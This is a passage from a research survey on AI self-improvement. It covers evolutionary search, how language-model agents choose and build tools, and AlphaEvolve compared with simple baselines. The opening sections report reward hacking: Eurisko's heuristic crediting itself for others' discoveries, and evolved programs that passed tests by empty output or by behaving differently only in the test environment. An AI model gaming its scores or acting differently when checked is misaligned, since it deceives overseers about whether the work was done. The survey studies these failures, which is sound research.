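Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth of up to about 1,000, which rose when the heuristic contributed to good discoveries. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached nearly the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see why until they watched it run. Whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard written in the ordinary code, so Lenat finally made a small part of the program impossible for them to change.

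This is score exploitation, also called reward hacking, in which the score rises although the system has not done the intended task. It requires no intent to cheat, because the search keeps random changes that gain credit, whether or not they are useful.

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of similar surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over land, found that some grew tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. He prevented this by letting each creature settle before the test began. Westley Weimer and colleagues used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and their test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The search found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

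Changing the test doesn't always help. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed the faster ones. The surviving programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs found only in that environment, but they kept copying quickly elsewhere. Such failures can arise from blind mutation in programs far simpler than a language model, though a collection of memorable stories can't establish how common they are.

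Selection can favour a trait that no part of the score measures. Lipson and Pollack ran their search on 16 processors at once. Simple robots took less time to simulate than complicated ones, so they finished their tests sooner and had more offspring.

### Searching for neural networks

In neural architecture search, each candidate is a neural network's layout: the operations it performs and the connections between them. The evaluator trains the network and measures its accuracy on examples not used in training. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used this method to find AmoebaNet-A, which they describe as the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-made designs. A larger version's first guess was correct for 83.9% of the photographs it was tested on from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, which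 was a record at the time. On the same hardware, evolution also reached good results faster than a well-known reinforcement learning method, especially early in the search.

Their main change to the usual algorithm was to remove the oldest network from the population, even if it had the best score. A layout therefore lasts only if its descendants also train well. This gives some protection against the null loop described earlier, since one lucky training run can't keep a layout in the population indefinitely.

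Some of the success may have come from the set of layouts searched rather than from the search method. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew layouts at random and stopped training the poor ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method of the time, on two standard benchmarks, one for images and one for text. They also found that none of the published methods they examined could be reproduced exactly from the search to the final test, and that most papers reported only the best network, presumably from a single run.

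Random search probably did so well because experts had already excluded most bad designs. They built the search spaces from layers known to work, so even a random combination was often decent. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well random search would do in spaces where good designs are rare.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched a space of this second kind. Its candidates were whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations, with no ready-made layers. Evolution first found simple neural networks. On variants of a standard image task, it then found better algorithms that used known techniques such as averaging a model's weights. When there was little training data, it produced something like dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on any one part.

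These techniques were already known, so the experiment is better evidence that evolution can rediscover good methods than that it can improve on them. It also comes closer to AI improving AI than the circuits and robots do, because it produced learning algorithms. But the search did not use those algorithms to find the next ones.

### What people supplied

People wrote the evaluator in all these experiments, and it often took them several attempts. Thompson first tried scoring only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. When he scored average voltages without the calibration constants, the search got stuck on circuits that just connected the input to the output.

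People also decided when to stop the searches. Thompson let his run for almost a thousand generations after the last visible improvement, and Lipson and Pollack stopped theirs after a few hundred. Eurisko partly automated this decision. It kept a separate list of tasks for Traveller and merged it back into the general list for games when it ran short of things to try, but Lenat had chosen the game and selected games as the topic.

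The representation, the form in which the program stores a design, was the choice with the least obvious effect. It determines what a small change can do. Lenat's first attempts to evolve heuristics failed because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, some over a page long, and nearly every change made it useless. Over six years, he and later Eurisko itself divided the blocks into many smaller fields, each with a known purpose. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple mutations began to produce a high percentage of useful heuristics. Language models later made this careful preparation less necessary because they can read a long program and propose a change that fits the rest of it.

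## Experiments on choosing and making tools

An agent usually chooses a tool by reading about it. If there are thousands of tools, a search program first shortlists those whose descriptions best match the user's request. The scaffold then puts each candidate's name, description and parameters into the model's prompt, and the model writes a call to one of them. The model normally hasn't tried any of the tools. Its choice depends on the text their providers wrote, what it learned about the tools in training, and the order of the list.

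### Choosing between equivalent tools

If several tools do the same job equally well, an unbiased agent should have no lasting favourite. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, tested this with real web services. They formed ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text, and generated 100 requests per group that all five could handle. Each request ran five times with the list rotated, so that every service came first once. Their bias score for a group is

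δ = ½ Σᵢ | Pᵢ − 1/5 |

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to service *i*. The score is 0 if the choices are spread evenly and 0.8 if the model always picks the same service. They calculated a second score in the same way for the five positions in the list. Because of the rotation, a model that always takes the first tool scores 0.8 for position and 0 for service, and a model that always takes the same service scores the reverse. Either way, the average of the two scores is 0.4.

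The seven models tested averaged between 0.25 and 0.38, so most were not far from these extremes. Qwen3 235B was the least biased. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp depended most on position (0.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most on the service (0.37), while GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA fell in between on both scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored much like Claude. Position mattered most in groups where no service stood out. None of these is a current frontier model, and larger models were noticeably less biased than smaller ones, so the figures may overstate the bias of today's agents.

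To find out what drove the choices, Blankenstein and colleagues altered the text about each tool. When they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group, about a third of Gemini's choices shifted. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. The best predictor of a service's popularity was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, but a statistical model using all seven features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation.

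Exposure in training also affects which tools a model chooses. After a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on another 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) full of material about one language-identification service, it chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. It had learned nothing about whether the service worked better than its rivals.

As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a separate model list every service that could handle the request, and then picked one of those at random. The model found 89% of the suitable services, and only 0.4% of the services it listed were unsuitable. Models can apparently tell which tools will work even when their preferences among those tools are arbitrary. Random choice is fair to the providers, but it would be a poor rule if one service were faster or more reliable. The services may not have been fully equivalent, since one weather service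 remained underused after the remedy, perhaps because the model had trouble calling it correctly.

### Praise, position and limits

Providers who want agents to call their tools have a reason to advertise in the tool descriptions. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether such advertising works on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang preregistered the main study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. In each trial, the model read a request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. Wang presented every pair of listings in both orders.

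Some listings contained praise with no checkable content, such as calling a weather tool world-class or popular with developers. Adding four kinds of praise at once raised a tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable fact, such as the forecast's resolution, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, the models chose the first one roughly 86% of the time.

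In those trials either tool could do the job, so the user lost nothing. In other trials, Wang praised a tool that could not do the job. Neither model ever chose that tool when it covered the wrong region or language. But when the tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Nano did much better when the limit was in the same unit as the request and far too small, as with an email tool that could reach only 3 of 120 recipients.

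Wang also rewrote the listings as structured fields, with each capability and limit on its own labelled line. For numeric limits, nano chose the tool that could do the job in these shares of trials:

| Format of the listing | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Nano could mostly compare the numbers in ordinary prose, so the main problem was that it gave more weight to praise than to the comparison. Presenting the information in fields reduced the effect of the praise, and removing the praise as well raised correct choices from 49% to 88%. For mini, the change of format made no clear difference, but removing the praise raised correct choices by 13 percentage points.

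Praise still had large effects, 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, when Wang ran the experiment on three kinds of task kept aside until the analysis was final. The distinction between numeric limits and limits of region or language is less certain, because Wang drew it after seeing the data and the main set had only four numeric cases for nano and two for mini. The preregistered results are also provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise contains no factual claims.

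In an earlier exploratory study of five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all five favoured listings with sales language. Four preferred the first position, while Claude preferred the second. A "Sponsored" label reduced the effect of sales language by 26 to 34 points in every model except DeepSeek. Warning the model that some tools belonged to commercial partners changed only Claude's behaviour, by 12 points. Registries, the public directories where agents find tools, could therefore do more than a warning can by shuffling the order of listings and showing each tool's limits as fields, if someone verifies those fields.

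### What Claude Code picks

When a developer asks a coding agent to "add a database" without listing options, the agent can pick any product it knows or write the code itself. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, surveyed these choices for the research firm Amplifying by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tools. They used 100 differently worded requests in 20 categories, four new software projects and three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), and ran each combination three times. Another Claude Code agent read the responses and identified a main choice in 2,073 of them.

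Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories but made up only 12% of all choices, so Ong and Vikati's headline finding that agents build instead of buying is overstated. Custom code was the most common choice for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) at 69%, user login at 48%, and, narrowly, real-time updates at 21%. In other categories, a single product often dominated. Agents chose GitHub Actions 94% of the time for automated testing and release, and Stripe 91% of the time for payments.

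Amplifying has a commercial interest in making these choices seem important. It calls the choices competitive intelligence, addresses the report partly to companies that sell developer tools, and advises them on how to be picked. It also published the prompts and raw responses, so outsiders can check the counts.

The counts are weak evidence of whether the agent chose well. Ong and Vikati point out that the agent may favor a product because it is good or because it appears often in the training data, and that their survey can't separate the two. The experiment on Qwen3-8B showed that exposure alone can raise a tool's share. Some choices were also almost automatic, such as using the FastAPI framework in a project already built on FastAPI.

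Newer models also tended to pick newer products. For connecting a JavaScript project to its database, Opus 4.5 chose the older Prisma 40% of the time and the newer Drizzle 60%, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. The project was the same, so the difference came from the model, but it could reflect better judgement or just more recent training data. To tell whether Drizzle was the better choice, someone would have to build the same application with each product and compare speed, faults and how much work later changes take.

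### How an agent makes and keeps a tool

The feature-flag system that Claude Code writes belongs to the user's project. An agent makes a tool for its own use in much the same way, but it has to store the tool and remember to use it again. *CUAWRIGHT* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold for this, designed for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Every action is a typed command.

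Suppose such an agent has to collect prices from 30 web pages. It can write a short script that extracts the price from a page and save the script in its workspace, which is an ordinary folder. It runs the script on one page, finds that it picked up the old price instead of the sale price, corrects it and runs it again. After that, it can call the script with the address of each remaining page. Lu and colleagues write the programs available at step *t* as

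𝒫ₜ = 𝒫_env ∪ 𝒫_agent(*w*ₜ)

where 𝒫_env is the set of programs supplied at the start and 𝒫_agent(*w*ₜ) the set that the agent has made and stored in its workspace *w*ₜ. The file remains there after the model has lost the earlier part of the task from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The reuse that Lu and colleagues report is within a single task. Tools that agents add to their own code, for all later tasks, belong to the section on agents that rewrite themselves.

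To measure how much the workspace helped, Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the file system on 105 desktop tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. The average score with partial credit fell from 67.9% to 55.5%, and the share of tasks fully completed fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. These drops are large, but the agent also uses files for notes, intermediate results and records of what went wrong. Without a run in which the agent can keep notes but not programs, we cannot tell how much of the loss came from the missing tools.

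### Inventing a tool without being told to

The agent in Live-SWE-agent, described earlier, made useful tools, but after every step it was reminded to consider making one. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies what agents do without a reminder, using a game in which the agent must open 9 to 11 locked doors within a limited number of actions. Each time the agent examines a door, it gets the key to a random door, often a key it already has, and a shard of one of two to four types. One pair of shards combines into a machine that can produce the key to any door. The agent is told that it can combine objects, but not that the machine exists.

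With ten doors, finding all the keys at random and using them takes about 39 actions on average, and the limit is 47. With three types of shard, the machine would reduce the average to roughly 28, with five or six actions to collect every type, two to find the right pair, and two for each door. The agent can therefore win without building anything, but building the machine improves its chances.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the probability of success into parts:

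S = C × R × E + G

C is the probability that the agent ever holds the right parts, R ("recognition") is the probability that it builds the machine once it holds them, E is the probability that it wins once it has built the machine, and G is the probability that it wins without building it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and several Qwen models played 180 games each. The larger models generally won more often and were better at collecting the parts and using the machine. But Opus built the machine less often than Haiku did, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion-parameter one, in both cases because recognition was lower.

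In a second experiment, the agent did not have to build anything. It had to do a long division and could call any of 4 to 20 tools with meaningless names. Exactly one of them would return the answer, but the prompt said only that the tools existed. The smallest Qwen3.5 model found the right tool in 29% of cases and the largest in 2%, but the largest solved more of the problems (88% against 46%) because it usually did the division itself. When the prompt said that one of the tools could solve the problem, the largest model found it in 60% of cases.

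The large models could find the tool but mostly didn't look for it. That was reasonable for the largest Qwen3.5 model, which could manage without it, but a mistake for Qwen3 32B, which solved none of its 180 problems by hand. Qwen3 32B found the right tool in only 6% of cases without the hint and 85% with it. A model that fails at the work and ignores an available alternative is misjudging its own ability, and that could matter more for self-improvement than a lack of skill at making tools.

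The tests are rather artificial. The agents had to try combinations or press unlabelled buttons in case something useful happened, whereas a programmer deciding whether to write a script usually has some idea of what it would do. The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models in the division test also ran with their reasoning mode off, and longer reasoning might have led them to test the tools or notice that their own answers were unreliable.

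### Building tools from a description

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can make tools that work. (This is a different group from the one behind Live-SWE-agent.) The test used 86 collections of tools, 508 tools in all, for purposes such as managing files and tracking finances. The model gets a description of what the tools should achieve, but no specification. It must decide which tools to provide and what inputs each one takes, and then write the programs.

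Xia and colleagues ran hidden tests on the tools, including strict tests with invalid and extreme inputs. They also gave the tools to a fixed agent, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to use on realistic tasks. Because the same agent used every collection, differences in its success reflect the quality of the tools rather than the agent's skill. The model that made the tools wrote everything in a single attempt in one condition, and had up to ten steps to run and repair its programs in the other.

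| Model that made the tools | Tools start and respond | Strict tests passed | Success of the fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% → 94% | 16% → 25% | 37% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% → 98% | 4% → 26% | 10% → 58% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33% → 97% | 11% → 21% | 29% → 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% → 69% | 0% → 12% | 1% → 33% |

Each arrow goes from the score for a single attempt to the score after test and repair. The values are from the main results table, which the paper's text sometimes contradicts. For example, the text gives Gemini's score on the strict tests after repair as 73%.

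Running the code helped every model in the table. Gemini improved mostly because its first attempts rarely started at all. The strict tests remained hard even after repair. Some failures on these tests may be harmless, because a tool that mishandles an invalid date can still be useful in ordinary cases. A sensible tool could also lose points if its design differs from the reference version that the tests were written for. This affects the fixed agent less, because it reads the descriptions of the tools it receives.

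*Tool-Genesis* measures design and coding skill, but none of the models tested had to decide whether a tool was worth making. An agent could therefore do very well on the benchmark and still make tools that nobody needs.

### What happens to a growing library

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) introduced EvolveTool-Bench, which tracks what happens when an agent stores its tools and relies on them later. Each session has 11 tasks in a fixed order. The first three use supplied tools, and the next two need a tool missing from the library. Later tasks let the agent reuse the new tools, combine them or apply them to awkward inputs, and one tests whether an earlier ability still works after the library has changed.

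In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran through eight sessions three times under each of five procedures. It completed 33.7% of the tasks that had a reliable check when it had only the supplied tools, and 35.8% when it could also write tools but not test or repair them. The difference of 2.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 7.3, so it could easily be due to chance. Under two procedures that made tools in a more elaborate way, it completed about 29%, which is not clearly worse than with the supplied tools alone. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of less than about 8 points.

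Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the tool-making runs and saved each tool's code. They tested each of the 222 tools on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had not seen. On the correctness tests, 215 of the tools (96.8%) gave no correct answers, though hand-written programs passed every test. In a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, one tool helped the agent complete 95% of a session's tasks but then failed every hidden correctness test.

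The likely reason is that the agent wrote each tool while working on a single task. A program that reads a data file may depend on details of that file, such as the number of records, and still produce the right answer for that task. It then fails on a file where those details differ. The check covers only the task's final answer, so the faulty tool goes into the library.

I would expect a tool with ten separate small errors to get some answers right, though, so a score of exactly zero for nearly every tool is suspicious. A single systematic fault could cause it, such as returning a list where the test expects a table. The hand-written programs show that a person who knows the required format can pass, but the agent may not have had enough information to work it out. If so, the 96.8% partly reflects unclear instructions. That figure also comes from a small model that wrote most of its tools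 without careful testing, and the Tool-Genesis results suggest that testing and repair can make a large difference.

The figures on reuse are similarly hard to interpret. In sessions where Haiku wrote tools without testing them, it failed the task two-thirds of the times it reused a tool. But the proportion was the same when it had only the supplied tools, so many of the tasks may have been too hard for it.

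### Making more tools and doing better

Agents that can make tools often make many of them. Lu and colleagues found that agents using CUAWright created 776 files and reused 24.7% of them. A script can save time even if the agent runs it only once, but most of these files never became lasting additions to what the agents could do.

*Is Bash All You Need?* reports no detectable gain in mean score from tool creation, which agrees with the result for Haiku. An agent with a command line can already do most things with the standard programs, and a new tool may only package a few commands the agent could retype. Such a tool could still save time or money without raising the score, so comparisons should record time and spending too.

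*The Tool Illusion* found that tools helped mainly when the model using them was weaker than the model that made them. The tools seem to pass on an ability that the stronger model already had. A company could benefit from this by paying for an expensive model to write tools once, then having a cheap model use them thousands of times. But the result is discouraging for self-improvement, because an agent that makes its own tools is as capable as the toolmaker.

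Reusable written instructions, often called skills, raise the same problem. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite *SkillsBench* (2026) as evidence that skills help with some tasks and harm others, especially when the agent wrote the skills itself. These gains and losses can therefore average out to near zero, but an agent that could tell which tasks skills help with would benefit overall by using them only for those tasks.

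### Separating judgement from coding skill

Most measures of tool making combine two abilities: recognizing which tool is needed and programming it well. An agent that programs well but makes unnecessary tools could get the same score as one that programs poorly but knows exactly which tool is missing.

Wang's trials with an unsuitable tool isolate a model's judgement about which tool to use quite well, because both tools already exist, one is clearly right, and the model writes no code. The trials with equivalent tools are less informative about judgement because they have no right answer. In the door game, building the machine takes one simple command, so poor coding can't explain why a model that has the parts doesn't build it. Comparing the same model with and without the hint in the division test controls for ability even better, because the model's abilities are identical in both conditions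 and only its knowledge of the tools differs.

In one setting of *Tool-Genesis*, the model receives the correct design for each tool and only has to write the program, which tests coding separately from design. Comparing Haiku's results with and without its own tools measures the combined effect of deciding, coding and reusing. Users care about this combined effect, but if the tools make no measurable difference, we can't tell from the comparison which part failed.

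A more direct test of judgement would run every task three times, with tool making required, forbidden, and left to the agent. Suppose making a tool raises the success rate from 40% to 70% on half the tasks, and lowers it from 70% to 40% on the rest because it uses up the budget. An agent that always makes a tool would succeed 55% of the time, as would one that never does or one that decides at random. An agent that always decides correctly would reach 70%. If the agent also scored 55% when free to choose, it could benefit from making tools but would be no better than chance at judging when to make them.

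## Evolving programs with language models, and what selection adds

The agents in the previous section wrote each tool in one or a few attempts. An evolutionary coding system makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single program, and bases new attempts on earlier ones that did well. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). It improves a program the user supplies, not its own code, so its results are evidence that a machine can find a better design, but not that it can redesign itself.

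### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a task description, an initial program and an evaluator. The initial program can be naive, such as one that puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a 5 × 5 grid and a 26th of radius 0.041 in a gap between them, for a total of 2.541. The evaluator runs the program, rejects the result if any circles overlap or cross the edge of the square, and otherwise returns the sum of the radii.

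AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring programs with high scores.
2. It puts the parent into a prompt with the task description and often some other good programs.
3. A language model proposes a change to the parent's code. For the circles, it might replace the fixed grid with a routine that shifts the centres and adjusts the radii in many small steps.
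4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. If the program works and scores well enough, AlphaEvolve adds it to the archive.

An archive can fill up with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques to counter this. The first keeps several populations, called islands, that evolve mostly separately. The second, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best in each group, so a long program competes only with other long programs.

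The evolving program produces a packing and can run its own numerical search to find one. The language model therefore only has to supply a good method, and ordinary software calculates the exact positions.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* and used to find new mathematical constructions. According to *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), FunSearch already had islands, favoured high-scoring parents and showed the model several earlier solutions at once. It evolved single functions, while AlphaEvolve can edit larger programs. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers often study open systems such as Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve aims to need fewer proposals by discarding those too similar to earlier ones and shifting work between language models depending on how well each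 has done.

### Records and expert help

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a procedure with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, describes this as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years and reports that the search started from a minimal code skeleton and took 15 mutations.

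Anyone can check this result by multiplying out the formulas. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists a later variant that also uses 48 multiplications but has no complex coefficients. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* presents finding a procedure with 47 multiplications as an open problem.

Most of the other improvements were small. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known figure in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. For the 26 circles, it raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, an increase of 0.07%. A mathematical record counts however narrow the margin, but the size of the margin matters when people compare search methods by percentage differences.

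Experts contributed a lot to this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers 67 problems, Georgiev, Tao and colleagues note that the user typically provides the evaluator. They also found that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether the search improved a bound or got stuck.

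Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has also used algorithms from AlphaEvolve in its own infrastructure. Neither these uses nor the records show that inheritance and selection were responsible for the programs, because the same language model might have found them if someone had asked it for a fresh solution a few thousand times.

### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert knowledge, and had $20 per problem to spend on model calls.

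One baseline sampled about 2,000 programs per problem independently. The other, which can be called sequential sampling, generated 20 programs per round. After the first round, each prompt included three programs chosen at random from those that had run successfully in the previous round. The process restarted after ten rounds, six times in all. Sequential sampling has inheritance but almost no selection, because a working program with a low score is as likely to enter the next prompt as a high-scoring one.

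The table gives five of the nine problems. Lower is better for the uncertainty inequality and higher for the rest.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
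| Sums and differences of sets | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include the two problems on which every method reached the same value.

Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected some rows. The kissing number problem also shows a limit of counting wins. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve there, 438 to 402, but the record was already 592, and comparing three poor results gives little evidence about which method could break it. AlphaEvolve did break it, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

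The same pattern held on two other kinds of task. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method could generate 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, so seeing earlier programs may have helped in the competitions. They were hard enough that first attempts almost never ran without errors, and both baselines needed an extra debugging step.

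These results carry some weight because Risi works at Sakana AI, which made ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work there, so they don't come from a rival. Papers that introduce a new evolutionary system often compare it with others of the same kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports beating ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems under matched conditions. Such comparisons can show which system is better, but not whether any of them is worth using instead of plain sampling.

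### Changing the problem instead of the search

The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into frequencies) can both stop taking negative values. Each candidate function is a weighted sum of standard building blocks, four in the usual formulation, and the program has to find good weights. AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the test all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but no further.

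Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight blocks and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The search had improved the old bound by about 0.0002, and the new formulation added another 0.0039.

People made this change. The search could not have made it, because the number of blocks was built into the evaluator. An agent might be able to propose such reformulations, but it would need permission to change its own evaluator, and someone would have to check that the new version is still the same mathematical problem.

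Small differences in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the 26 circles contains expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and using a particular kind of optimiser. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct errors that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If so, comparing methods on the same prompt can be misleading when the developers of one method wrote that prompt.

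### Searching for better scaffolds

The experiment closest to self-improvement, ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), searched for agent scaffolds instead of mathematical bounds. These scaffolds are short programs that might, for instance, ask a language model for an answer and then for a critique of it. A meta agent writes scaffolds, tests them, and uses the results to write more.

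Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling at designing scaffolds for questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. The searches chose scaffolds by their scores on the 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times, and the final test used the 2025 questions. As a control, they hand-wrote a majority-vote scaffold that sends the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

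On the 2025 questions, the scaffolds chosen by the three searches all did worse than majority voting. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% from the 2024 questions, while majority voting's fell by about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the drop for majority voting but not the larger drop for the scaffolds. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen scaffolds ten times each on the 2024 questions, the scores were lower than those recorded during the searches. In these retests, the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were about equally good.

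The searches had picked lucky scaffolds, much as the null loop accepts lucky proposals. In an invented example, a search produces 50 designs that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each on 90 independent questions. A design's measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 90), or 5.3 percentage points. The best of 50 such scores lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean:

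expected best score ≈ 50% + 2.25 × 5.3% ≈ 62%

The search reports a gain of 12 points although every design is the same. On new questions, the winner scores about 50% again.

The real experiment was less noisy than this because it asked 30 questions three times each, and a question that the model almost always gets right, or almost always gets wrong, adds little randomness. If the model had a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the standard deviation would be 3.2 points and the expected best score about 57%. But repeating the same questions can't show whether a scaffold suits only those 30.

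Testing every design much more thoroughly would be expensive, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend retesting only the most promising ones. In the example, a search could retest the top ten designs on 300 new questions each, for a total of 7,500 answers, half as many as testing all 50 designs on 300 questions. If the search ignores the first scores and picks the design with the best new score, the expected winning score falls to about 54%. A last test on fresh questions would remove the remaining error.

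With retesting and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a better scaffold than the ones chosen earlier, but it was about as good as majority voting over ten answers, which a programmer can write in a few lines. GPT-4.1 nano is a weak model, and a stronger one might make better use of a complicated scaffold.

### Counting tokens

Gideoni and colleagues gave each method the same amount of money, but many papers give each method the same number of proposals. That favours evolution, because its prompts contain the parent and other programs from the archive, while a prompt for a fresh solution contains only the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues measured the difference in token use across 600 logged runs. They ran each of three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 iterations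 per run, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the language model. An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and a fresh solution used between 4,000 and 6,000. Independent sampling could therefore make nearly six attempts with the tokens used for one evolutionary proposal.

Oved and colleagues also drew 8,000 fresh programs per task and compared their best scores with evolution's at equal numbers of tokens. Evolution won 11 of the 15 comparisons by 5% or less and was marginally behind in one. It won the other three by 23 to 28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible.

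Evolution's average advantage was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens, so the choice of unit made less difference than the paper's title suggests. At equal tokens, independent sampling got about six times as many attempts as evolution but gained little from them, because the model was mostly no longer producing better solutions. The final doubling of the number of samples did not raise the best score on circle packing and raised it by at most 3.6% on any other task.

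A margin below 5% can still matter. Evolution's lead on circle packing was 1 to 4%, while AlphaEvolve beat the old record for 26 circles by only 0.07%, so on a problem like this a 4% lead can separate an ordinary solution from a record.

Oved and colleagues also point out that their budgets favour sampling. They stopped each comparison when the pool of fresh programs ran out, after using only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. At that point evolution was still improving and sampling had levelled off, so the reported margins are lower bounds on evolution's advantage in longer runs. However, the calculation divided evolution's tokens among whatever number of runs worked best, and a user would not know that number in advance.

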